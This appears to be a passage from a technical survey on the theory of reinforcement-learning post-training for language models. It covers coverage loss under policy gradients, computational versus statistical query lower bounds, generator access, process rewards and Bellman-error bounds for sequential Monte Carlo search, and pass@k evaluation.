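where $R$ is the reward of the finished response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this kind of factorisation by starting from the last token, where $F$ equals the reward, and working backwards. When the token probabilities are multiplied together, the intermediate values of $F$ cancel and leave the best policy over whole responses. But $F$ averages exponentials. With a small $\beta$, it is close to the largest reward that the base model can plausibly still reach, and a maximum of linear functions is generally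 not linear.

For the hidden string of digits, this assumption requires features that contain most of what a prefix checker would report. After a wrong digit, no continuation earns any reward, so the best policy keeps the base model's probabilities. After a correct prefix, it must strongly favour the next correct digit. A linear softmax can do both only if some combination of the features singles out the correct digit, and does so only after correct prefixes. The learner still has to find that combination. Without such features, MTSS does not avoid the exponential search.

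### Losing and keeping coverage during training

SpannerSampling always draws from the base model. Ordinary training methods draw from the model they are changing, so the base model's coverage helps them only if training preserves it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can fail to preserve it. They measure coverage by the expected number of draws until a policy produces an optimal response, averaged over prompts. In their hard problem, this number is at most 6 for the base model, so 26 draws contain an optimal response with 99% probability. Yet REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, even with exact gradients, because the probability of the optimal response first falls to nearly zero.

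This can happen while the average reward is rising. When every response has its own weight, the gradient for response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$, where $J$ is the average reward. A common, good response can therefore gain weight faster than a rare, better one. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability $1/6$, a good one has reward 0.9 and probability $2/3$, and a bad one has reward 0 and probability $1/6$. The gradients are 0.039, 0.089 and $-0.128$, and a small step along them lowers the probability of the best response. As that response becomes rarer, its gradient shrinks.

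A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also lets the optimal response nearly disappear. Huang and colleagues instead penalize divergence from the policy from the previous stage. Each stage can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If the learner solved every stage exactly, the policy after $t$ stages would be proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{t\eta r}$, where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. Its shortfall would be at most $\log(C_0)/(\eta t)$, where $C_0$ is the base model's coverage by their measure.

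For linear softmax policies, they prove that a simplified version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, finds an approximate solution with about $C_0 B^3/\varepsilon^3$ gradient steps and $d$ times as many samples, where $B$ bounds the scale of the linear reward. This training-time method therefore uses a number of steps and samples polynomial in coverage. But every sample needs a reward, so the bound on reward queries grows with $C_0$, unlike the bound for SpannerSampling. They also count a draw from the current softmax policy as one sample, as with the strong oracle.

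A learner can also divide a long search into a sequence of easier tasks. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) applies SpannerSampling to tasks of increasing difficulty, starting each one from the best policy for the previous task. If each of twelve tasks makes the final response ten times as likely, the coverage coefficient is about 10 at every stage, compared with $10^{12}$ for going directly to the final task, so the learner needs exponentially fewer oracle calls. This reduction requires an efficient way to sample from each intermediate policy. If the learner produces every draw by rejection sampling from the previous policy, a draw at the second stage takes about 100 draws from the base model, and a draw at the twelfth takes about $10^{12}$.

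## Whether a query lower bound is computational or statistical

Foster and colleagues count reward queries and sampling calls separately, so it is clear which resource each bound limits. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count only reward queries, and their Theorem 10 gives an exponential lower bound on them. In a remark after the theorem, they contrast this bound with Jia and colleagues' result that a learner can fit a reward model to a polynomial number of trajectories. They write that the learner may still need exponentially many queries, whether to the true reward or to the fitted model, and conclude that the barrier is computational and not statistical. The distinction matters in practice because faster algorithms can help with a computational barrier, while a statistical one calls for more or better feedback.

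Their argument has four steps, and they leave the last one unstated:

1. A polynomial number of labelled trajectories is enough to fit an accurate reward model.
2. Some problems require exponentially many reward queries.
3. The requirement is the same for queries to the true reward and queries to a fitted model.
4. A learner with a fitted model already has the information it needs, so its queries cost only computation.

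Jia and colleagues proved the first claim under a coverage assumption, and Theorem 10 establishes the second. The other two depend on what the learner can do with the reward function and on whether both theorems can apply to the same learner.

### An unknown reward

Theorem 10 is about a learner that does not know the reward function. In the theorem's hard problem, the weight vector $w^\star$ encodes randomly chosen correct responses. The margin condition holds for every combination of these responses, so it does not narrow down $w^\star$. In the earlier example with $H = 20$, $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, there are about $2^{21{,}600}$ possible vectors.

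Suppose this learner has unlimited computation. It can list every possible vector and cross out those that contradict the rewards received so far. After $l$ different failed queries on a rare prompt, the remaining vectors still allow $10^{20} - l$ responses to that prompt, all equally likely. Neither the base model nor the other prompts help to narrow these down, so the learner can do so only with another query, which makes the barrier statistical by the usual definition.

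### A reward model the learner can only evaluate

Suppose the learner has a copy of the reward function on its own computer but uses it only as a black box, submitting complete responses and receiving scores. It still has to try a large share of the $10^{20}$ responses to a rare prompt, because the proof of Theorem 10 counts guesses, and that count does not depend on where the scores come from.

However, this learner already has all the information it needs. With unlimited computation, it could score every response and keep the one that earns 1. Each query is a run of a program, so the running time is at least the number of queries, and the barrier is computational. This is the case where the remark's conclusion is right.

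Whether a query lower bound is computational or statistical depends on who runs the reward function, not on whether it is the true one. A developer's own test suite supplies true rewards for programs, and only computing time limits its use, so a bound on those queries is computational. If the learner must instead query a learned reward model on another company's server, with a cap on the number of calls, the bound is statistical, because a faster computer doesn't give the learner more calls.

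A fitted model can also differ from the true reward in ways that affect the search. Take a class of $10^{20}$ candidate functions that score each string of twenty digits 0 or 1. After a million random labelled strings, the earlier guarantee limits the fitted function's error rate to about 5 in 100,000. That still allows $5 \times 10^{15}$ misclassified strings. If the model wrongly accepts all of them, a random search finds one after about 20,000 evaluations. The search is then short, but its result is almost certainly wrong. Queries to the fitted model can therefore replace queries to the true reward only if the model is accurate on the few strings that matter, and a small average error does not ensure this.

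### A reward model the learner can read

A learner that fitted the model itself can read the model's parameters as well as evaluate it, so the guess-counting proof does not cover such a learner. An exponential lower bound in that case would need a separate proof that no fast algorithm can find a rewarded response from the parameters.

For the linear model behind Theorem 10, there is a fast algorithm. Suppose the fitted reward model stores $w^\star$ and gives 1 to the response in which every token has the highest score after the tokens before it. By the margin condition, this is the correct response. The learner computes

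$$\langle w^\star, \phi(x, y_{1:h-1}, a)\rangle$$

for each of the $k$ possible next tokens $a$, keeps the token with the highest score, and moves on. The first token is correct, so the margin condition applies to the second position, and so on to the end. This takes $Hk$ score computations, or 200 in the example, and no reward queries. The weights do not have to be exact either. Features have length at most 1, so an error vector shorter than $\gamma/2$ changes the gap between two scores by less than $\gamma$, and the correct token still wins.

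The same total reward can be easy or hard to search depending on how the fitted model divides it among the steps. For the hidden string of twenty digits, let $c_h$ be 1 if the first $h$ digits are correct and 0 otherwise, with $c_0 = 0$. One step-level model gives the whole score at the last step and zero at every earlier step, so the earlier rewards do not guide the search. Another gives $c_h - c_{h-1}$ at step $h$, which is 1 for a correct first digit, $-1$ for the first mistake after it, and 0 otherwise. Both models assign the same total to every string, so outcome labels cannot distinguish them. A learner that evaluates the second model step by step finds the string in at most 200 evaluations.

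Reading the reward function can help even when its structure is less simple. Suppose each prompt is a number, and the correct response is the pair of ten-digit primes whose product is that number, with the smaller prime first. The checker multiplies the two primes and compares the result with the prompt. A learner that can only submit responses has $10^{20}$ strings of digits to choose from. If it can also read the checker's code, it can see that the task is factoring and use Pollard's rho method, which factors a number of this size in on the order of 100,000 steps.

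### Rewards that are known but hard to earn

With larger primes, the learner can know the reward function exactly and still be unable to find a response that earns the reward. If each prime has 309 digits, checking a response is still almost instant, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers can factor the product in a practical amount of time. Multiplying large primes is a candidate one-way function, which is a function $f$ that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. Any one-way function gives a reward of this kind, where the prompt is $z = f(x)$ for a random $x$ and the reward is 1 if the response $y$ satisfies $f(y) = z$. A learner with unlimited computation could solve the task without any reward queries by applying $f$ to every possible $y$.

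Boolean circuits give an example that rests on a weaker assumption. Let the prompt describe a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with $H$ input bits and one output bit. The response is the circuit's input, and the reward is its output. The learner can inspect every gate and compute the reward of any response in one pass through the circuit, but finding an input that earns 1 is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a circuit of polynomial size can perform any such check. A fast method for finding rewarded inputs would therefore solve every problem in NP. Cook proved the corresponding result for logical formulas in 1971. The knapsack task of Botta and colleagues has another fully known reward of this kind.

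NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many circuits that arise in practice are easy to solve. The circuits must also vary from prompt to prompt, because a program could have a rewarded input built in for any one fixed circuit. The problem remains difficult when each prompt has exactly one correct response, as Theorem 10 requires. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast randomised algorithm for formulas with exactly one solution would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.

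Prefix rewards would make the circuit task easy for the learner, but only by shifting the hard computation to the checker that supplies them. A perfect checker must decide whether some choice of the remaining bits makes the circuit output 1. With such a checker, the learner needs at most $2H$ queries. But this decision problem is NP-complete, so no checker can be fast on every circuit unless P = NP. The low query count of process-reward training therefore reflects the total computation only if prefix scores take little computation to produce.

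One-way functions need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a learner could quickly decide whether any solution of $f(y) = z$ begins with 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and find the remaining bits the same way, so no one-way functions would exist. But P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and still easy on random inputs.

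*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on 28 November that the P versus NP question was still open and that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had released separate proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes. The proofs do not settle P versus NP itself, but they show that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a function of a square table of numbers.

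It is less certain that any particular function is one-way. *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell.’* (Croucher) explains that modern cryptography depends on puzzles that are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to solve. Basu and Sabin wrote that no AI had publicly broken a widely used encryption algorithm. But *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems. According to the report, government agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. A fast factoring algorithm would make the example with 309-digit primes easy, but it would not change the circuit example.

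### Whether the data already contain the answers

The remark's argument still has a gap between its first two claims. Jia and colleagues' guarantee assumes coverage. In text, every prefix is a separate state, and the best policy always writes the correct response. So if the concentrability ratio for the best policy is at most $C$, the data policy must write that response with probability at least $1/C$ on every prompt.

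The sharper form of the reward-fitting theorem requires about $HCL/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $L$ is the logarithmic size of the reward class. On average, a dataset of that size contains at least $HL/\varepsilon^2$ correct responses, whatever the value of $C$. For one prompt with a hidden string of twenty digits, $L$ is about 46. At an error of 0.1, the dataset would then contain about 92,000 copies of the correct string, each labelled 1, although one copy would be enough.

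With many prompts, the learner can discard the failures and train on the successes as ordinary labelled examples. This is outcome training with a success probability of at least $1/C$, so on the order of $C/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled trajectories are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The learner needs neither a reward model nor any further reward queries.

If the data policy instead guesses at random on the rare prompts, $C$ is $10^{20}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. A dataset of realistic size may still yield a reward model with a tiny average error. For example, a model that assigns reward 0 to every string is wrong on only one random string in $10^{20}$, but it contains no information about which one.

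The first two claims therefore do not describe the same learner when each prompt has one correct response and the states are prefixes. If $C$ is polynomial in $H$, a dataset of polynomial size contains the correct responses, so the learner does not need an exponential search. If $C$ is exponential, the theorem gives no polynomial guarantee for fitting a reward model that identifies the correct responses. The two theorems are consistent because they assume different data, so reconciling them does not require a computational barrier.

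Some other rewards do have a gap like the one in the remark. Suppose 100 points form a hidden network. A response splits the points into two groups, and its score is the share of links that run between the groups. Every score is a weighted sum with one unknown weight for each of the 4,950 pairs of points, so 4,950 noiseless labels on suitably varied responses are enough to determine the whole network. The responses can be generated by coin flips, and the data need not contain a best division.

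The learner now knows the reward exactly, but finding the best division is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that Goemans and Williamson published in 1995 quickly finds a division with at least 87.8% of the best score on average. Håstad later proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the best score, or about 94%, is NP-hard. Above that level the barrier is computational, since the learner needs only a modest number of trajectories to obtain the reward function.

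### Four tests

A barrier is computational if unlimited computation would remove it, and statistical otherwise. This test must keep the data and the budget for outside queries fixed, because extra calls to an outside checker give the learner more information as well as more work. The other tests help find the cause of a barrier. They work best one at a time, since a learner with both a complete reward function and unlimited computation can solve any of these search problems.

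The results of adding correct examples need the most careful interpretation. An example may supply a fact that the learner could not have known, such as the hidden string, or the result of a computation that it had too little compute to perform, such as the factors of a large number. Success after adding examples therefore shows that the learner lacked correct responses, but not why it could not produce them. The test should include new prompts, because the factors of one number do not help the learner factor another.

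| Change | If the barrier disappears | If the barrier remains | Hard problem of Theorem 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant unlimited computation, with the same data and outside queries | It was computational | It is statistical | Remains |
| Reveal the reward function in readable form | The learner lacked information about the reward, or a fast way to extract it | The search itself is hard, and a proof must rest on an assumption such as P ≠ NP | Disappears: greedy decoding takes $Hk$ score computations per prompt |
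| Allow queries about prefixes | Outcome scores were too coarse, but the prefix checker may be doing the hard computation | The shortage lies elsewhere, for example in drawing rare responses | Disappears: about $Hk$ queries per prompt are enough |
| Add correct examples | The data or the base model lacked correct responses | The examples do not carry over to new prompts, or learning from them is itself hard | Disappears for the prompts in the examples, remains for the others |

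## Restarting from partial answers and learning step rewards

Queries about prefixes remove the exponential search in the hard problem of Theorem 10. They require a language model that can continue from a partial answer and a checker that can score one. A learner may have neither, since some services return only complete responses and automatic checkers usually score only finished answers.

### Fresh rollouts and stored prefixes

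*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies how much a learner can find out about a base model through different kinds of access. In the most restricted setting, every query starts a fresh rollout, which is a complete response that the base model writes from the prompt. The reply may even include the full next-token distribution at every prefix along the rollout, but it contains no information about other prefixes.

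Suppose two base models differ only at the prefixes in some set $U$, which a rollout enters with probability $\rho$. Rollouts that miss $U$ look the same under both models, however much detail the reply contains. After $g$ rollouts, the total variation distance between the learner's data under the two models is therefore at most $g\rho$. By the two-point method, naming the right model with probability $2/3$ takes a distance of at least $1/3$, so

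$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{3\rho}.$$

Rege applies this bound to a family of models with a hidden path, a secret string $z$ of $H$ tokens. After a correct prefix, the model gives the next token of $z$ a probability of

$$p_+ = \frac{e^\lambda}{e^\lambda + k - 1},$$

and gives each of the other $k-1$ tokens $p_- = 1/(e^\lambda + k - 1)$. After any mistake, all tokens are equally likely. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model favours the path.

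For $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the correct token has a probability of 0.731. If two paths of length $H = 100$ differ only in their last token, their models differ only after the first 99 correct tokens. A rollout produces all 99 with probability $0.731^{99}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and telling the two models apart takes at least $9.8 \times 10^{12}$ rollouts. With full next-token distributions, a million rollouts would still reveal roughly the first 45 tokens.

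Now let the learner store a prefix, return to it, and extend it by one token at a time. At each position it draws $m$ next tokens from the current prefix, keeps the most frequent one, and moves on. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given position goes wrong with probability at most $(k-1)e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$, where $\Delta = p_+ - p_-$. For a total failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{2}{\Delta^2} \log\frac{H(k-1)}{\delta} \right\rceil .$$

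With $\delta = 0.05$ this gives $m = 72$, and the learner recovers the whole path from 7,200 sampled tokens. More informative replies reduce that number further.

| Access to the base model | Queries for $H = 100$ |
|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts with full next-token distributions | at least $9.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Sampled next tokens at stored prefixes | 7,200 |
| Probability of any complete response the learner submits | 200 |
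| Most likely next token at stored prefixes | 100 |

The order of the last three rows is specific to this family. Rege constructs another family in which the same token is the most likely one at every prefix, so asking for it reveals nothing, but sampling tokens at the same prefixes still reveals the hidden structure.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its next-token distribution at any prefix, so this barrier affects only learners with limited access. Stored prefixes also help only when the base model's next-token distributions are informative. In the earlier example of twenty digits, a base model that guesses at random has the same uniform distribution at every prefix, so returning to a prefix is useless without a checker that can score it.

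### The same gap in outcome training

Rege extends the result to training with outcome rewards and a KL penalty. Rege varies access to the model while keeping the reward fixed, and counts queries to the base model, whereas Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu varied the type of reward under fixed access.

All the difficulty comes from one prompt. Its only rewarded response has a known opening of $D$ tokens, a hidden middle of $L$ tokens, and a final token that is one of two candidates. The base model mildly favours the correct opening and middle but chooses the final token uniformly. The reward is just large enough that the best policy produces this response about 80% of the time.

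A learner that can store prefixes follows the known opening, then recovers the middle by sampling as before. One reward query settles the final token, and the learner can then write down the optimal policy exactly. A learner with $g$ fresh rollouts and $q$ reward queries faces some version of the problem where its probability of finding a near-optimal policy is at most

$$g\,p_+^D + \frac{q}{N} + \frac{4}{N-q}, \qquad N = 2k^L .$$

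The first term bounds the chance that any rollout gets through the opening. The second is the chance that a reward query hits the right response by guessing, and the third accounts for the final policy being right by luck.

For $D = 80$, $L = 19$, $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, a learner that uses stored prefixes can complete the task with 1,164 base-model queries and one reward query, with a failure probability of 5%. A learner limited to fresh rollouts and a few reward queries needs about 51 billion rollouts to succeed two thirds of the time. If reward queries were not limited, it could ignore the base model and try all $N$ possible responses, about a million here. This is why Rege's exponential separation keeps the number of reward queries constant as $H$ grows.

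### Advantages as step rewards

The learner still needs scores for steps. One common source is a policy $\mu$ that finishes partial answers, with the outcomes showing how promising each one was. Let $Q^\mu(s,a)$ be the average reward still to come if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\mu$ makes all later choices. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the same average when $\mu$ chooses the current action too. The advantage is the difference,

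$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

For a language model with a yes-or-no outcome, the advantage of a token is how much it changes the probability that $\mu$ finishes correctly.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, good or bad, can serve as a process reward. When transitions are deterministic, as in text, the proof takes one line. The advantage at step $h$ equals $r(s_h,a_h) + V^\mu(s_{h+1}) - V^\mu(s_h)$, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum:

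$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h) = R(\tau) - V^\mu(s_1).$$

The last term does not depend on the response, so any response that maximises the total advantage also maximises the outcome. When transitions are random, the identity holds on average.

Summing $Q^\mu$ instead can lead to the wrong policy. In Jia and colleagues' example, the first action gives no reward and leads to state $b$ or $c$. In $b$, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0. In $c$, action 0 gives $2/3$ and action 1 gives $1/2$. The policy $\mu$ goes to $b$ and always takes action 1 at the second step.

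| Route | True total | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, then action 0 | $1$ | $0 + 1 = 1$ | $0 + 1 = 1$ |
| $b$, then action 1 | $0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| $c$, then action 0 | $2/3$ | $1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6$ | $1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3$ |
| $c$, then action 1 | $1/2$ | $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$ | $1/2 + 0 = 1/2$ |

A learner that maximises the sum of $Q^\mu$ goes to $c$ and loses $1/3$. The first action's $Q$-value already includes the reward that $\mu$ would earn later, and the second $Q$-value counts later reward again. Within a single state, $Q^\mu$ and $A^\mu$ rank the actions identically, so the mistake arises only when a training method adds the values along a trajectory. Jia and colleagues note that language model developers widely use approximate $Q$-functions as rewards.

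In practice the learner has to estimate the advantage. If its estimate has mean squared error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$ under some distribution $\nu$ of states and actions, the policy that is best under the estimate loses at most $2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}}$. Here $C$ is the largest state-action concentrability of any policy with respect to $\nu$. In text, where every prefix is a separate state, $C$ is at least $k^H$, so the bound is of little use without further assumptions.

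The theorem allows any $\mu$, but some choices guide a search far better than others. For the hidden string of twenty digits, let $\mu$ be the policy that always continues a correct prefix correctly. A correct digit then has advantage 0 and the first mistake has advantage $-1$, so the advantages are as informative as a prefix checker. If $\mu$ guesses at random, a correct first digit raises the chance of success only from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-19}$. The advantages still add up to the outcome minus a constant, but almost all of the total comes from the last few digits.

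### When nearly every rollout fails

To estimate the value of a prefix, the learner runs $\mu$ from it several times and records the fraction of runs that succeed. Each rollout uses one reward query. Suppose $\mu$ gets each digit right with probability 0.5, and the learner runs 100 rollouts per prefix.

| Correct digits so far | Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
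| 5 | 1 in 32,768 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 91% |
| 15 | 1 in 32 | 4% |

For the first half of the string, correct and incorrect prefixes both nearly always receive an estimate of zero. Scoring every prefix of one response this way takes about 2,000 reward queries, most of which provide no information.

More rollouts would help, but getting the first success from a short prefix takes nearly as many attempts as solving the problem outright. After that success, the learner has a complete correct response and no longer needs the step score for that prompt. Rollouts therefore can't supply the exact prefix checker that makes process-reward training efficient unless $\mu$ already succeeds reasonably often. Even on easier prompts, the learner needs about 200 rollouts from each prefix to distinguish a 50% chance of success from a 40% chance by two standard errors.

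Developers usually spread this computation over many prompts by fitting a value model $\hat V$, which predicts the final outcome from a prefix. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes the standard method, least squares on rollout outcomes. With unlimited data and a rich enough model class, this method recovers the true values. But those values can be hard to fit. In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, the value at many positions is a parity function, which gradient descent learns poorly.

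A small average error again does not guarantee useful scores, since after five correct digits a model that predicts zero is off by only 0.00003. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that, in general, no efficient algorithm can give useful guarantees from a bound on the additive error of $\hat V$ alone. The ratio between $\hat V$ and the true value matters more.

### Bellman error and the cost of search

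Recent theory treats search as sampling. The target distribution $\pi^\star$ multiplies the base model's probability of each response by its outcome score and rescales the results to sum to 1. If only one response earns a reward, sampling from $\pi^\star$ means finding it. Let $V(s)$ be the average outcome when the base model $\pi_0$ finishes prefix $s$. A learner that knows $V$ exactly can sample from the target one token at a time, because

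$$\pi^\star(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{V(sa)}{V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \mathbb E_{a \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)}\big[V(sa)\big].$$

The second identity is a Bellman equation, in which the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later. A fitted model $\hat V$ usually violates this equation. The Bellman error measures the violation as the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, at every prefix $s$, $\hat V(s)$ and $\mathbb E[\hat V(sa)]$ differ by a factor of at most $1 + \varepsilon$.

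*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) proves lower bounds in terms of this error. In its oracle model, the algorithm can sample next tokens from the base model and look up $\hat V$ at any prefix, and $\hat V$ is exact for complete responses. The main restriction is that the algorithm can output a response only if it has queried every prefix of it.

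Suppose adding one token never changes $\hat V$ by more than a factor of $L$, and the algorithm must come within a total variation distance of $1/3$ of the target on every problem. Without any limit on the Bellman error, the scores may give no useful guidance, and the worst case takes time of order $L^{2H/3}$. If the Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon$, the lower bound falls to the order of

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2H/3}.$$

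In the proof, the most probable responses could lie in any one of exponentially many branches. An algorithm that tries too few branches is unlikely to find the right one, however it chooses them.

For $H = 100$ and $L = 2$, the first bound is about $10^{20}$, ignoring constants. A Bellman error of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lowers it to $5 \times 10^{11}$, an error of 0.1 to about 600, and an error of 0.01 to about 2. The exponential growth in $H$ disappears when $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, because $(1 + c/H)^H$ never exceeds $e^c$.

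In that regime, Zhu and Lu prove that sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) works in polynomial time. SMC keeps $N$ partial answers at once. At each step it extends every one of them by a token from the base model and weights each by $\hat V(\text{new})/\hat V(\text{old})$. It then draws $N$ partial answers from this weighted collection, so promising ones tend to multiply and poor ones to disappear. To come within a distance $\delta$ of the target, it is enough to keep

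$$N \;\ge\; \frac{L^6 H\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}$$

partial answers. With $L = 2$, $H = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 12 million. Zhu and Lu also analyse a method that writes one full draft at a time and accepts or rejects it with a Metropolis–Hastings test. Its time grows like $LH^3$, up to logarithms, and only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

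### Errors that accumulate and errors that do not

Zhu and Lu show in their appendix that if $\hat V$ is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon_g$ of the true value at every prefix, SMC needs only on the order of $L^6 (1+\varepsilon_g)^6 H/\delta$ partial answers, even when $\varepsilon_g$ is a constant. They describe a Bellman error of order $1/H$ as the only regime that avoids exponential time, but that holds only for guarantees based on the Bellman error alone.

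A model whose scores are 50% too high on some prefixes and correct on the rest can have a Bellman error of 0.5. An error that large allows exponential time in the worst case, but SMC takes only polynomial time with this model. The hard problems behind the lower bound must therefore involve small errors that compound from step to step until $\hat V$ is far from the true value. A Bellman error of 0.5 permits this, since a factor of 1.5 per step grows to about $4 \times 10^{17}$ over 100 steps.

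The simplest method samples each token once, in proportion to $\pi_0(a \mid s)\hat V(sa)$, and never revises it. Even a constant-factor error in $\hat V$ can make this method fail. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example with three equally likely tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in which any response without a $c$ earns a reward of 1. The fitted model overestimates the value of every prefix ending in $a$ by 10%, so the method picks $a$ about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 tokens this adds about 240 extra $a$'s, nearly five standard deviations, so its responses hardly overlap with typical responses from the target. They all still earn the reward, but their distribution is wrong, which matters if the developer wants variety or faithfulness to the base model.

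In a second example, $\hat V$ lags by one step, so its score for a prefix does not depend on the latest token. The simple method therefore can't use the scores to choose a token, and it reproduces the base model. But the score after one more token shows whether the previous token was good, which suggests letting the algorithm delete tokens.

The paper's algorithm, VGB, does this with a random walk on the tree of prefixes. From prefix $s$, it moves to the extension $sa$ with weight $\pi_0(a \mid s)\hat V(sa)$ or deletes the last token with weight $\hat V(s)$. Half the time it stays where it is, which is required for the proof. If $\hat V$ is exact, the weights of all the extensions add up to $\hat V(s)$, so the walk is equally likely to go forwards or backwards and takes on the order of $H^2$ steps to cover $H$ tokens. If $\hat V$ is too high at a prefix, the walk is more likely to enter that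 prefix but also more likely to backtrack from it, so the error does not build up.

If $\hat V$ is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon_g$ of the true value everywhere and complete responses get exact scores, VGB comes as close to the target distribution as desired in about $H^2(1+\varepsilon_g)^4$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at a partial answer, so the learner repeats it up to about $H$ times, for a total of order $H^3$ steps. A weaker guarantee holds when the ratios of estimated to true value and of true to estimated value are bounded only on average over prefixes drawn from the target. Bounding them on average over prefixes from the base model is not enough, although rollout data usually come from that model.

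Botta and colleagues collected prefixes after which a trained language model had made a mistake, and let the model continue again from the same place. It completed 33% of them correctly. Deleting one token first raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%, so the problem had often begun several tokens before the visible mistake.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that SMC can also tolerate errors that are small only on average. Their bound on the total variation distance is

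$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\mathrm{tok}}\,(1 + C_{\chi^2})}{N}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the token-level coverage coefficient for the target. $C_{\chi^2}$ bounds the chi-square divergence at every prefix length, which compares the target's distribution over prefixes with the one that $\hat V$ implies. It averages over prefixes from the target, so bad scores on prefixes that the target rarely visits may do little harm. With $H = 100$, $C_{\mathrm{tok}} = 2$, $C_{\chi^2} = 1$ and a distance of 0.1, the bound calls for 4 million partial answers. SMC can extend them all in parallel, whereas VGB has to take its steps one after another.

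The same paper proves that even with a constant $C_{\mathrm{tok}}$ and values correct to within a constant factor, any particle method that doesn't look ahead needs a number of partial answers that grows at least as fast as $\log H/\log\log H$. The known algorithms use a polynomial number, which is far above this lower bound.

Experiments support the theory as an account of sampling. When Golowich and colleagues made a model imitate its own behaviour under a different prompt, both coverage and the accuracy of $\hat V$ predicted how far SMC's output was from the target. On Math500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, SMC with 32 partial answers beat choosing the best of 32 complete responses on most problems. But the measured quality of $\hat V$ did not predict accuracy on Math500, and a larger divergence often went with more correct answers. A correct solution need not be a typical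 sample from the target, so a bound on sampling error can fail to reflect what makes a step score useful for solving problems.

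## Experiments with language models

Real prompts have more in common with each other than the prompts used to prove the worst-case bounds, so trained language models might do better than the bounds suggest. Comparing a model's likelihood quantile (its success probability on its hardest prompts) before and after training would test this directly.

### Two Qwen3 models on Math-500

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared two released models, Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version Qwen3-8B, on the 500 problems in Math-500. They estimated each model's success probability on a problem as the share of its 64 completions that were correct. The post-trained model had the higher success-probability quantile at larger target errors, but both models' quantiles were zero below some threshold. They concluded that post-training had not enabled the model to solve problems that the base model had almost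 no chance of solving.

Sixty-four completions can't distinguish a probability of zero from a small one. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success probability, which Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx 3/n .$$

For $n = 64$ this bound is 4.6%. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would score zero out of 64 with probability 94%, and a model with a success probability of $10^{-20}$ would almost certainly score zero too. In the earlier example with twenty digits, going from the first success probability to the second multiplied the number of reward queries by about $10^{17}$. Even 8,192 failures only put the success probability below about 0.04%, and a bound of one in a million takes 3 million failures.

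Some correct responses may have had a probability of exactly zero only because of the sampling settings. A softmax model gives every token a positive probability, but the experiment sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step and cut off the least likely 5% of the probability. The two curves also rank each model's problems separately, so they do not show whether the same problems stayed at zero.

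### What pass@k measures

The dispute over whether outcome training goes beyond the base model relies mostly on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers usually draw $n \ge k$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and use the unbiased estimate

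$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

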